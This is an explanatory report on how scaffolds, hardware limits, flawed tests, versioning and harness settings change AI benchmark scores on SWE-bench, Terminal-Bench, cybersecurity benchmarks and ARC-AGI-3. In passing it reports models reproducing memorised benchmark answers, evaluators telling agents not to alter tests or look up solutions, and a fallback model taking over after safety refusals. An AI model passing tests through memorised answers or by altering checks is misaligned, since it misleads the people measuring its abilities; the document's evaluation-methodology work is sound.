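3. The model chooses an action, for instance a command that searches the code for the diagram tool. The scaffold runs the command in the container and sends back the output.
4. Step 3 repeats until the model submits a fix or reaches a limit on time or tokens.
5. The harness runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some failed before the human fix and should now pass. Others passed already and should still pass, since a good fix doesn't break anything else.

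The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Terminal-Bench works much the same way. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of a task in version 2.0: an instruction, a container, a set of tests, and a worked solution. That version had 89 tasks and came with a reference scaffold, Terminus 2, that works with any model.

Evaluators also make many smaller decisions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that its prompt tells the model not to change the tests, because a model that sensibly renames a function could fail hidden tests that use the old name. Epoch AI also switches off network access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix. Terminal-Bench's maintainers left the internet on in version 3.0 and told agents not to look for solutions to the tasks, an instruction they found "surprisingly effective".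 An agent can therefore consult online documentation on Terminal-Bench 3.0 but not on Epoch AI's version of SWE-bench Verified.

### Changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. It doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. If GPT-5 scored 65% with its worst scaffold, an 11-point gain would bring it to 76%, but an 11% relative gain would bring it to about 72%.

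Even on the smaller reading, the effect is large, at about 7 points. The best score on the benchmark rose by only 6 points (from 74.9% to 80.9%) in the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Older models show gaps of a similar size or larger. Brand and Denain list these pairs of scores:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
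|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3% | 70.2% | 7.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 23.0% | 33.2% | 10.2 points |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33.0% | 57.6% | 24.6 points |

The DeepSeek row compares Epoch AI's own run with the developer's figure, so other settings may have differed as well.

Much of the difference comes from the tools. SWE-agent, one of the early scaffolds, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that checks for mistakes. Brand and Denain found that these tools worked better than ordinary commands, but that some models often couldn't call them at all, which made the attempt fail. Developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others, so a model can do badly on an unfamiliar one for reasons that have little to do with programming. Some scaffolds also have the model write several fixes and pick one, which raises the score and the cost.

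Epoch AI tries to be fair to the two leading developers by including an editing tool in Anthropic's style and another in OpenAI's in its current scaffold. It introduced this scaffold on 12 February 2026, along with upgraded containers and token limits, and ran key models again. It found that scores improved significantly, although the models had not changed. Because Epoch AI made these upgrades together, the improvement can't be credited to the scaffold alone.

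The new scores still didn't match the developers' scores. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post about the upgrade, lists a score of 68% for GPT-5.1 on Epoch AI's scaffold, compared with 76.3% in OpenAI's report. With about 500 problems in each run, the standard error of the difference is roughly 2.8 points, so chance probably doesn't explain a gap of 8.3 points. The post attributes the difference to the scaffold, which is plausible, but OpenAI may also have used a different prompt or token limit.

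### 477, 484 or 500 problems

Some evaluators leave problems out. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* states that all SWE-bench runs used a fixed subset of 477 problems that OpenAI had validated on its own infrastructure. Epoch AI uses 484, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though its later releases used all 500. The missing problems typically have tests that need network access or incompatible software versions.

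A score on 477 problems limits what the score on all 500 could be. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477, or 70%. If it would have failed all 23 missing problems, its full score is:

334 / 500 = 66.8%

If it would have solved all of them, its full score is:

(334 + 23) / 500 = 71.4%

The true effect is probably far smaller than this range. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 problems it excludes would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one run had solved 11 of those 16, so they are not all impossible. OpenAI may have excluded different problems, but omissions this small are unlikely to explain a gap of several points.

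### Tests that reject good fixes and accept bad ones

The hidden tests for the Pylint problem import a function named `get_annotation`. The engineer who wrote the original fix chose that name, and the bug report doesn't mention it. A model that fixes the diagram tool correctly but gives its function a different name will fail the tests.

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by filtering an older benchmark, found many such cases when it audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws:

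- 35.5% had tests that demand particular details of the code, as in the Pylint problem.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the problem description doesn't mention. One mathematics problem describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others.
- 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flawed ones among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. In 2025, Brand and Denain estimated 5% to 10% from a smaller review.

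Models nevertheless solve some of these problems, and OpenAI suspects that they remember the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about 6 points to its score. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model mentioned in its written reasoning that later versions of Django have it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce human-written fixes or details of the problem text for certain tasks. Two models run under identical settings could therefore score differently because one remembers more of the test.

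OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. In July it audited SWE-bench Pro too. Of the 286 tasks an automated filter flagged, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracts the recommendation.

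The top model had already scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible because some broken tasks are too easy rather than too hard. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

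A project may also reject code that passes the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rates averaged about 24 points below the SWE-bench scores. If every model lost 24 points, their ranking would stay the same, but test results alone can't show whether that happens.

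### Terminal-Bench 2.0 with more memory

The computer that runs the benchmark can also affect the result. Anthropic noticed this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommended an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. An evaluator can use the recommendation as a guaranteed minimum, a limit, or both. Anthropic's system used it as both and shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the limit. The official leaderboard ran on a more lenient system that let tasks exceed their allocation temporarily.

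Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement (1x) to no ceiling at all. It used the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. Its report gives these results for three of the settings:

| Ceiling | Tasks that failed because of infrastructure | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x the recommended resources | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
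| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Between 1x and 3x, infrastructure failures fell by 3.7 points but the success rate barely changed, so most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no ceiling, failures fell by only 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every task that stopped crashing had succeeded, more than 2 points of that rise must have had another cause.

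Anthropic's explanation is that generous limits allow approaches that can't work under tight ones. One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models start by installing a large set of standard data science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. The limits therefore affect whether the benchmark rewards economical code or good use of plentiful resources.

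Suppose model A writes code that needs few resources and scores 60% under either limit, while model B tends to use large packages and scores 57% under the tight limit and 63% under the loose one. Changing the limit would turn A's 3-point lead into a 3-point deficit. A reversal like this could happen, because Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction in several Claude models but varied in size. It hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

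The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran each of 227 problems ten times and found that providing five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It has also seen success rates change with the time of day, perhaps because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it hasn't measured this formally.

Anthropic recommends publishing both the guaranteed resources and the ceiling, and treating leads of less than 3 points with scepticism until the settings are documented and matched. It seems to have followed its own advice for Claude Mythos Preview. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a third-party summary of results, reports that the model scored 82% using Terminus 2, with five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, the recommended resources guaranteed and a ceiling of three times that amount. The summary adds that OpenAI used a specialised setup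 for GPT-5.4's 75.1%, which makes the comparison inexact.

### When a new version needs new scores

Terminal-Bench's maintainers now give every task a flat limit of eight hours, and leading models rarely reach it. They also use the version number to show which old results still count:

- A change in the first digit means that evaluators must run the models again, for example because the tasks or the resources changed.
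- A change in the second digit means that they can keep the models' work but must grade it again.
- A change in the third digit means that the old scores still stand.

This makes the version number more informative than most course numbers, since a college can usually revise Statistics 101 without renumbering it. Readers still have to check which version a score comes from. In the maintainers' results for version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%. OpenAI lists Sol at 37.3% and Fable 5 at 44.5% on version 4.0, so a 0.6-point lead for Sol became a 7.2-point lead for Fable 5. The tasks and limits had changed between versions, and OpenAI may not have used the maintainers' settings.

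Shared limits suit some models better than others. When Terminal-Bench's maintainers ran version 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and had trouble staying within its maximum output length. The maintainers note that they had not turned on a longer limit that might have helped.

### A common scaffold or each developer's best

Evaluators disagree about which scaffold to use. Some run every model in the same one, so that any difference in scores comes from the models. SWE-bench's team does this in its "Bash Only" ranking, which uses a simple scaffold built around a command line. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the latest results because the AI companies had not produced them. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also describes a uniform setup for all models. Vals AI runs most models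 on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, but it ran at least one, Composer 2.5, in Cursor CLI.

The other approach is to run each model in the product its developer built for it. Few customers use GPT-6 Astra through mini-SWE-agent, and a common scaffold may hold back a model trained for different tools. In *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 67 on its Coding Agent Index in OpenAI's Codex, about the same as Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, at less than half the cost per task. A company choosing a coding tool would probably find this more useful than a score from a scaffold it won't use.

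The trouble with the common scaffold is that someone has to choose it, and the choice can favour one model. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page on a site that collects published results, lists scores for several models on three scaffolds:

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 74.6 |
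| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes second of these five on SWE-agent and last on mini-SWE-agent. Each column is a fair comparison in that every model used the same scaffold. The figures are second-hand, and differences of a point or two could be chance, but Sonnet 4.5's 7.6-point drop is harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.5 leads in all three columns, so its lead doesn't depend on which of them is used.

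A controlled test supports the same conclusion, though its evidence is weaker. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on tau-bench, the customer service test, using each of the four scaffolds included with it. Changing the scaffold shifted a single model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet on one scaffold and came last on another.

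Each combination of model and scaffold had only 15 tasks, with one attempt at each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. Even if the better scaffold had gained four tasks and lost none, a split that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight:

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences and treat the results only as estimates. Haiku 4.5 also simulated the customer throughout, although it was one of the models tested.

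Their other experiment, on ComtradeBench, is stronger evidence against the idea that a common scaffold isolates the model. In this benchmark, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result by itself. On one task, seven models submitted identical data and all got full marks. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four still got full marks, but GPT-4o fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to zero. The shared scaffold had hidden these differences by doing the steps for every model. ComtradeBench is an extreme case, and mini-SWE-agent leaves far more to the model, but every scaffold makes some decisions for the model.

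Using each developer's best scaffold creates a different problem, because the result then combines the model with a company's engineering. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model also risks tuning it to the benchmark. A developer may also take more care with its own model than with a rival's. The three sets of scores for Terminal-Bench 2.1 are consistent with that possibility. The first two columns come from R&D World's chart, and Terminal-Bench's maintainers published the third.

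| Model | OpenAI's figure | Anthropic's figure | Maintainers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4 | 84.3 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.5 | – | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.3 | – | 75.7 |

OpenAI's figures for its own two models are 4.1 and 8.6 points above the maintainers' figures, and Anthropic's figures for its own two are 0.5 and 3.8 points above. OpenAI's figures for the Claude models are almost the same as the maintainers'. GPT-5.6 Luna therefore scores 0.9 points above Claude Fable 5 in OpenAI's figures but 8.1 points below it in the maintainers'. The developers may have used more reasoning effort or a better scaffold. That is legitimate if they disclose it, but it would make their tables poor evidence of how their models compare with rivals.

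Anthropic's tables have a related weakness. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog post about the documentation for Fable 5, Anthropic copied rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications instead of rerunning the tests. The post also reports that in 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 took over after a safety refusal.

Both approaches are valid, but for different purposes. Someone tracking progress in models should use a common scaffold, preferably more than one, while someone buying a product should look at that product's score. Terminal-Bench's maintainers avoid some of the confusion by naming both the model and the scaffold, as in "GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex)". The scaffold isn't always made by the model's developer. For example, they ran GLM 5.2, an open model, in Anthropic's Claude Code, and naming both lets readers see that the 5.1% score is for that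 pairing.

### What readers can compare in the GPT-6 Astra table

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, since followed by *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, includes more notes on settings than many results tables do, but the notes are more helpful for some rows than for others.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude score listed | What OpenAI discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% (Fable 5.1) | No note on scaffold or hardware |
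| OSWorld 2.0, using a computer | 72.6% | 70.2% (Opus 5) | The benchmark's authors reproduced the Claude score under official settings |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% (Fable 5) | GPT-6 Astra had an extra instruction |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 68.1 (Opus 5) | An outside organisation's index |

According to a general note, every score is "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across a model's reasoning settings. This is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but it favours models with more settings. If a model has four equally good effort levels, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of the four will be about 1.5 points too high on average. This bias roughly cancels out in a comparison with another four-level model, but it accounts for most of a 2-point lead over a model with only one level.

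On Terminal-Bench 4.0, readers can safely conclude that GPT-6 Astra beats Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 19.1%. The 38.8-point gap is larger than any scaffold or hardware effect described above for SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. Readers can also be fairly confident that Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.3%, because OpenAI had little reason to give its own older model a much worse setup. They can't tell whether Astra is better than Claude Fable 5.1.

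FrontierCode scores are harder to compare, even between OpenAI's own models. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on it by 3.9 points, but the note about the extra instruction mentions only GPT-6 Astra. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the prompt.

The Coding Agent Index is the easiest coding row to interpret, because one outside organisation, Artificial Analysis, tested the models and names the product each one ran in. OpenAI's table has no score for Claude Fable 5.1 in that row, perhaps because none was ready in time. Artificial Analysis gives the model 70 in Claude Code, the highest score on the index and 3 points above GPT-6 Astra.

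## Cybersecurity benchmarks: when the released test differs from its description

OpenAI's notes on GPT-6 Astra are useful only if they match what OpenAI ran. A benchmark's documentation must also match the released test, and it can be as misleading as an outdated course description. In a September 2026 audit, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues checked the documentation of eight cybersecurity benchmarks against the code and data their creators released.

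They also ran ten models on 48,662 questions from these benchmarks. Two are commercial models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four are general open models (Gemma-4, Qwen3.6, Llama-3.3 and GPT-OSS), and four specialise in cybersecurity (Primus-Nemotron, Primus-Merged, Foundation-Sec and RedSage-Qwen3).

### Documented, released and standardised versions

The audit separates three versions of each benchmark:

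- The documented version is what the benchmark's paper and other documentation describe.
- The released version is what the public code and data actually do.
- The standardised version is what the auditors' own harness does. It keeps the questions and answer key, but applies common rules for prompts, sampling and scoring wherever the task allows.

Berriche and colleagues compared the documented and released versions of each benchmark on nine settings, or 72 in all. The versions matched on 28 settings. The documentation left 36 undefined, and they counted the other 8 as contradictions, so the documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 61% of the settings.

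Only three of the eight contradictions are plain conflicts between documentation and code. Three more are between two code examples released with RedSage-Bench. One is a SECURE setting that no released code applies, and one is a constant missing from AthenaBench's paper. Missing information is therefore a much more common problem than wrong information.

SecBench's paper reports 47,910 questions, but the public release has 3,000. The audit could use only 661 of those, the multiple-choice questions in English.

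### One CyberMetric score, from the paper to the result

*CyberMetric* (2024) introduced 10,000 questions on cybersecurity, along with a smaller set of 500 that human experts had checked. The audit used the smaller set. Primus-Merged got a very low score on it:

1. The paper specifies a temperature of 1.0 and two limits on which words the model may choose from.
2. The released code sets none of these, so in the audit the model always chose the most likely next token.
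3. The prompt tells the model to reply in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter.
4. On 343 of the 500 questions, Primus-Merged continued the instructions instead of answering, for example by explaining what X meant.
5. The scorer searched for "ANSWER:" followed by A, B, C or D, found nothing, and marked these questions wrong.

The model scored 17.2%. When the auditors applied the sampling settings from the paper, it gave a letter more often and scored 57.2%. In total, 274 questions changed between right and wrong. The net gain was 200, so 237 became right and 37 became wrong. By the paired formula used for GPQA Diamond, the gap is:

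(237 − 37) / √274 = 12.1 standard errors

Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the paper's sampling settings didn't solve the whole problem.

| Version of CyberMetric | GPT-5.4 | Primus-Merged | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released code | 96.0% | 17.2% | 4.0% |
| Released code with the paper's sampling settings | 96.2% | 57.2% | 4.8% |
| Standardised harness | 96.0% | 86.0% | 95.2% |

Gemma-4 usually repeated the placeholder "ANSWER: X" word for word, whichever sampling settings the auditors used. The standardised harness replaced the placeholder with a clearer instruction and always chose the most likely token. The prompt was the more serious fault, because making the code match the paper would still have left Gemma-4's score below 5%.

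### Fifteen kinds of fault

Berriche and colleagues looked for 15 kinds of fault in each benchmark and found 34 cases among the 120 combinations.

| Stage | Fault | Benchmarks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nearly all questions test recall, or nearly all test analysis | 5 |
| Questions | The answer key contains errors | 7 |
| Prompt | A placeholder confuses some models | 1 |
| Prompt | The instructions conflict with the wording of questions | 1 |
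| Prompt | The prompt format doesn't suit a model | 2 |
| Running the model | A stopping rule cuts off the answer | 2 |
| Running the model | The length limit is too short for the service | 1 |
| Running the model | Sampling differs between paper and code | 1 |
| Scoring | Two rules for finding the answer disagree | 2 |
| Scoring | The scorer leaves unreadable answers out of the total | 3 |
| Scoring | Higher is better on one task and worse on a similar one | 2 |
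| Scoring | The score depends on whether the prompt includes examples or asks for reasoning | 1 |
| Combining | Answer probabilities and written answers give different scores | 2 |
| Combining | Similar tasks have different rules for partial credit | 2 |
| Combining | Percentages have different denominators | 2 |

The auditors found the most faults in CTI-Bench (eight) and the fewest in SecBench (two). SecBench probably isn't the better-built test, though. Its release included no prompt or scorer, so the auditors had less to check.

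Some of these faults can reduce a strong model's score to zero or nearly zero. SecEval's code limits replies to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The scorer then searched the error messages for the letters A to D and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a 16-token limit, it scored 81.4%. RedSage-Bench's code stops a model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 produced one while still reasoning, so it scored 0% instead of 85.9%.

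A fault can also raise a score. On a CTI-Bench task that asks for the type of weakness behind a software flaw, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were right, and the scorer ignored the rest:

2 / 2 = 100%, but 2 / 1,000 = 0.2%

Neither figure says much about Gemma-4, which scored 70.9% on this task under the standardised harness.

Errors in the answer key are harder to count. The auditors flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half the models with readable answers gave the same answer and the key marked it wrong. An AI checker with access to authoritative sources examined 998 of these and found the key wrong on 238, which is 24% of the checked questions and about 0.5% of the whole audit. The true share could be higher, because this method misses errors that didn't produce this kind of agreement.

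### How far scores and rankings moved

The table shows the average score of the ten models before and after standardisation, and the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the ranking reverses completely.

| Benchmark | Questions | Original average | Standardised average | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS (MMLU's computer security questions) | 100 | 68.8% | 83.0% | −0.47 |
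| SecEval | 2,189 | 39.3% | 71.4% | 0.03 |
| SECURE | 2,502 | 72.7% | 88.2% | 0.65 |
| CTI-Bench | 4,610 | 45.7% | 47.0% | 0.64 |
| AthenaBench | 8,100 | 48.0% | 58.3% | 0.42 |
| CyberMetric | 500 | 59.4% | 92.3% | 0.73 |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,000 | 75.2% | 84.6% | 0.71 |
| SecBench | 661 | 59.8% | 81.9% | 0.50 |

Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Berriche and colleagues name GPT-5.4 as the exception, but their SecEval ranking evidently uses its repaired score of 81.4%. If they had used the 0.3% that the released code produced, GPT-5.4 would have risen from last place to first, and the correlation for SecEval would have been about −0.5.

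The rankings matter most to anyone choosing a specialised model. On MMLU-CS, three of the four specialised cybersecurity models originally ranked in the top three. Under the standardised harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma-4 led with 90%, and all four specialised models fell by three to seven places. The exact order is uncertain because MMLU-CS has only 100 questions, but the correlation between the two rankings was still negative when the questions were resampled.

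### Why some scores can't share an average

CTI-Bench has five tasks. Three of them report accuracy, the share of questions the model got right. A fourth asks the model to rate how severe a software flaw is on a scale from 0 to 10, and reports the average error, so lower is better. Suppose models A and B both have 70% accuracy on one task, with average errors of 0.8 and 1.9 on the severity task. A plain average gives:

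A: (70 + 0.8) / 2 = 35.4

B: (70 + 1.9) / 2 = 35.95

B comes out ahead because it made larger errors. AthenaBench avoids this by converting the error into a percentage:

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − error / 7.7)

The formula divides by 7.7, the constant missing from AthenaBench's paper, so an error of 1.9 becomes a score of 75%. If it divided by 10, the full length of the scale, the score would be 81%. Even with the constant known, 75% here doesn't mean that the model got three quarters of the questions right.

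Partial credit causes a similar problem. In CTI-Bench's fifth task, models must name the group behind an attack. Llama-3.3 named the right group on 22 of 50 questions, or 44%. A more lenient rule in the released code also gives credit for related groups, which raises the score to 70% for the same answers.

The audit therefore leaves the severity and attribution tasks out of CTI-Bench's average score, but its published rank changes seem to include them. If the models are ranked by the three remaining tasks, none moves more than two places and the correlation is 0.93. The audit reports moves of up to five places and a correlation of 0.64, which fits an average over all five tasks much better. But the 0.93 correlation makes the original ranking look more reliable than it was, because Gemma-4 held second place thanks to a 100% score based on two answers. It would have been last if unreadable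 answers had counted as wrong.

### How much depends on the auditors' choices

When a paper and its code disagree, or neither gives a setting, the auditors have to choose one. Berriche and colleagues call their harness a diagnostic tool, not a universally correct evaluator, and list four choices that others could reasonably make differently:

- An AI judge finds each model's answer, whatever its format.
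- Unreadable answers count as wrong.
- Attribution answers get no credit for a merely related group.
- Models write out their answers, where the scorer could instead compare the probabilities of the options.

The paper justifies using an AI judge by noting that none of the eight benchmarks sets out to test formatting. That's fair for measuring knowledge, but a company whose software expects a single-letter answer would want to know how often a model returns something else. The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the ten models tested. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the other nine, the two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, so favouritism probably had little effect.

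The choice between written answers and probabilities matters more, because each method can give a model a much lower score than the other does. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with written answers and 86.6% with probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with written answers and 59.2% with probabilities.

Some of the "original" scores also depend on the auditors' choices. The auditors had to write SecBench's prompt and scorer, so its 22-point rise compares two of their own setups. For MMLU-CS, the original column scores written answers, while the official code compares probabilities. The official method still gives a correlation of about −0.6 for the eight open models, so the reversal there doesn't depend on that choice.

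Standardisation also lowered some scores. Primus-Nemotron's fell from 87% to 76% on MMLU-CS, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 78.0% to 71.8% on SecEval. The audit's evidence is strongest where the released code failed, such as when a service rejected every request. It is weaker on which model is better, because another reasonable harness could produce a third ranking.

### Cyber scores and decisions about safeguards

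AI developers use cyber evaluations to decide how much protection a model needs. Every member company of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the group's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Under these frameworks, a developer adds safeguards when a model reaches a set level of capability and could enable serious harm without them.

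OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, and strengthened protections against misuse and against harmful actions by the model itself. According to the card, comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. The change log records that, nineteen days after publication, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test.

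The cyber section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to trusted cyber defenders, gives more detail on settings. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of it, says that Anthropic turned thinking mode off, used the default effort and sampling settings, and gave the model a tool for reasoning between steps. Infrastructure problems limited Anthropic to 35 of the 40 security challenges in Cybench. The model had a 100% success rate on those 35, so its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 87.5% to 100%.

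Epoch AI found that scores on several benchmarks first used to compare Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were also close to the maximum, which hid a large gap in the ability to build exploits. The gap appeared on newer, harder benchmarks.

A wrong setting can do more damage in a safety decision than in a ranking. If two models lose 10 points to the same fault, the gap between them stays the same. But a developer checking one model against a fixed threshold sees a score 10 points too low, and may conclude that the model needs fewer safeguards than it does. Staff could easily miss a loss of 10 points, though they would surely investigate a leading model that scored 0.3%.

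The audit doesn't show that developers' own cyber evaluations contain such faults. Four of the eight benchmarks it covers consist almost entirely of recall questions, whereas Cybench and similar tests require a model to carry out a task. Task-based tests have more settings that can go wrong, but developers may also check them more carefully.

For safety decisions, evaluators have good reason to look for a model's best performance, even if that makes comparisons between models less fair. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever scaffold worked best on its FrontierCyber tasks. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and said that the results therefore don't describe the models as the public uses them. Both models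 solved the test, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses.

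## ARC-AGI-3 and MLPerf: benchmark names with rules for official results

The AI Security Institute told readers that it had tested models without their usual safeguards. A benchmark's maintainer can ask everyone who reports a score to disclose such test conditions, and can also run the official tests itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, does much of this for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has stricter rules for MLPerf, a family of tests that measure how fast computers train and run AI models.

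### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the tasks as abstract, turn-based games with no explicit instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds and plan a series of moves. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, so a model can't get far by remembering facts. People can solve all of them, but every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

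A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline. In lairv's *ARC-AGI-3* thread on the forum Hacker News, critics pointed out that the formula squares this ratio:

level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that finishes the level in 40 gets 25%, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean that the model solved many levels slowly or solved very few.

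The critics also objected that the baseline was the second-best first attempt by a human, not an average one. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, instead defines the baseline as the median number of actions among people who completed the level. ARC Prize may have changed the rule, or it may use one baseline for scores and another for comparisons with people. The choice matters because OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

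### What the model can remember between moves

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, describes how the official harness handled each move at that time:

1. The harness sends the model a text version of the screen and the number of the level.
2. The model reasons privately, chooses an action and may write a brief note.
3. The harness carries out the action. It keeps the action and the note but discards the private reasoning.
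4. Once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

If a model works out on move 12 that red tiles open doors but doesn't write this down, it has to work it out again on move 13. Even a written note may disappear later in a long game.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

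ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features designed by each model's developer. For OpenAI's models, these are the two features that OpenAI had requested.

### GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the September model, on its hidden games at six levels of reasoning effort.

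| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Standard runs also cost more, at $26,098 to $49,791 each, compared with $17,332 to $23,457 with the adapter. Across reasoning effort levels, scores ranged over 45 points under the Standard harness but stayed within about 3 points with the adapter. The gain from changing the harness therefore varies so much with reasoning effort that no single correction would convert one kind of score into the other.

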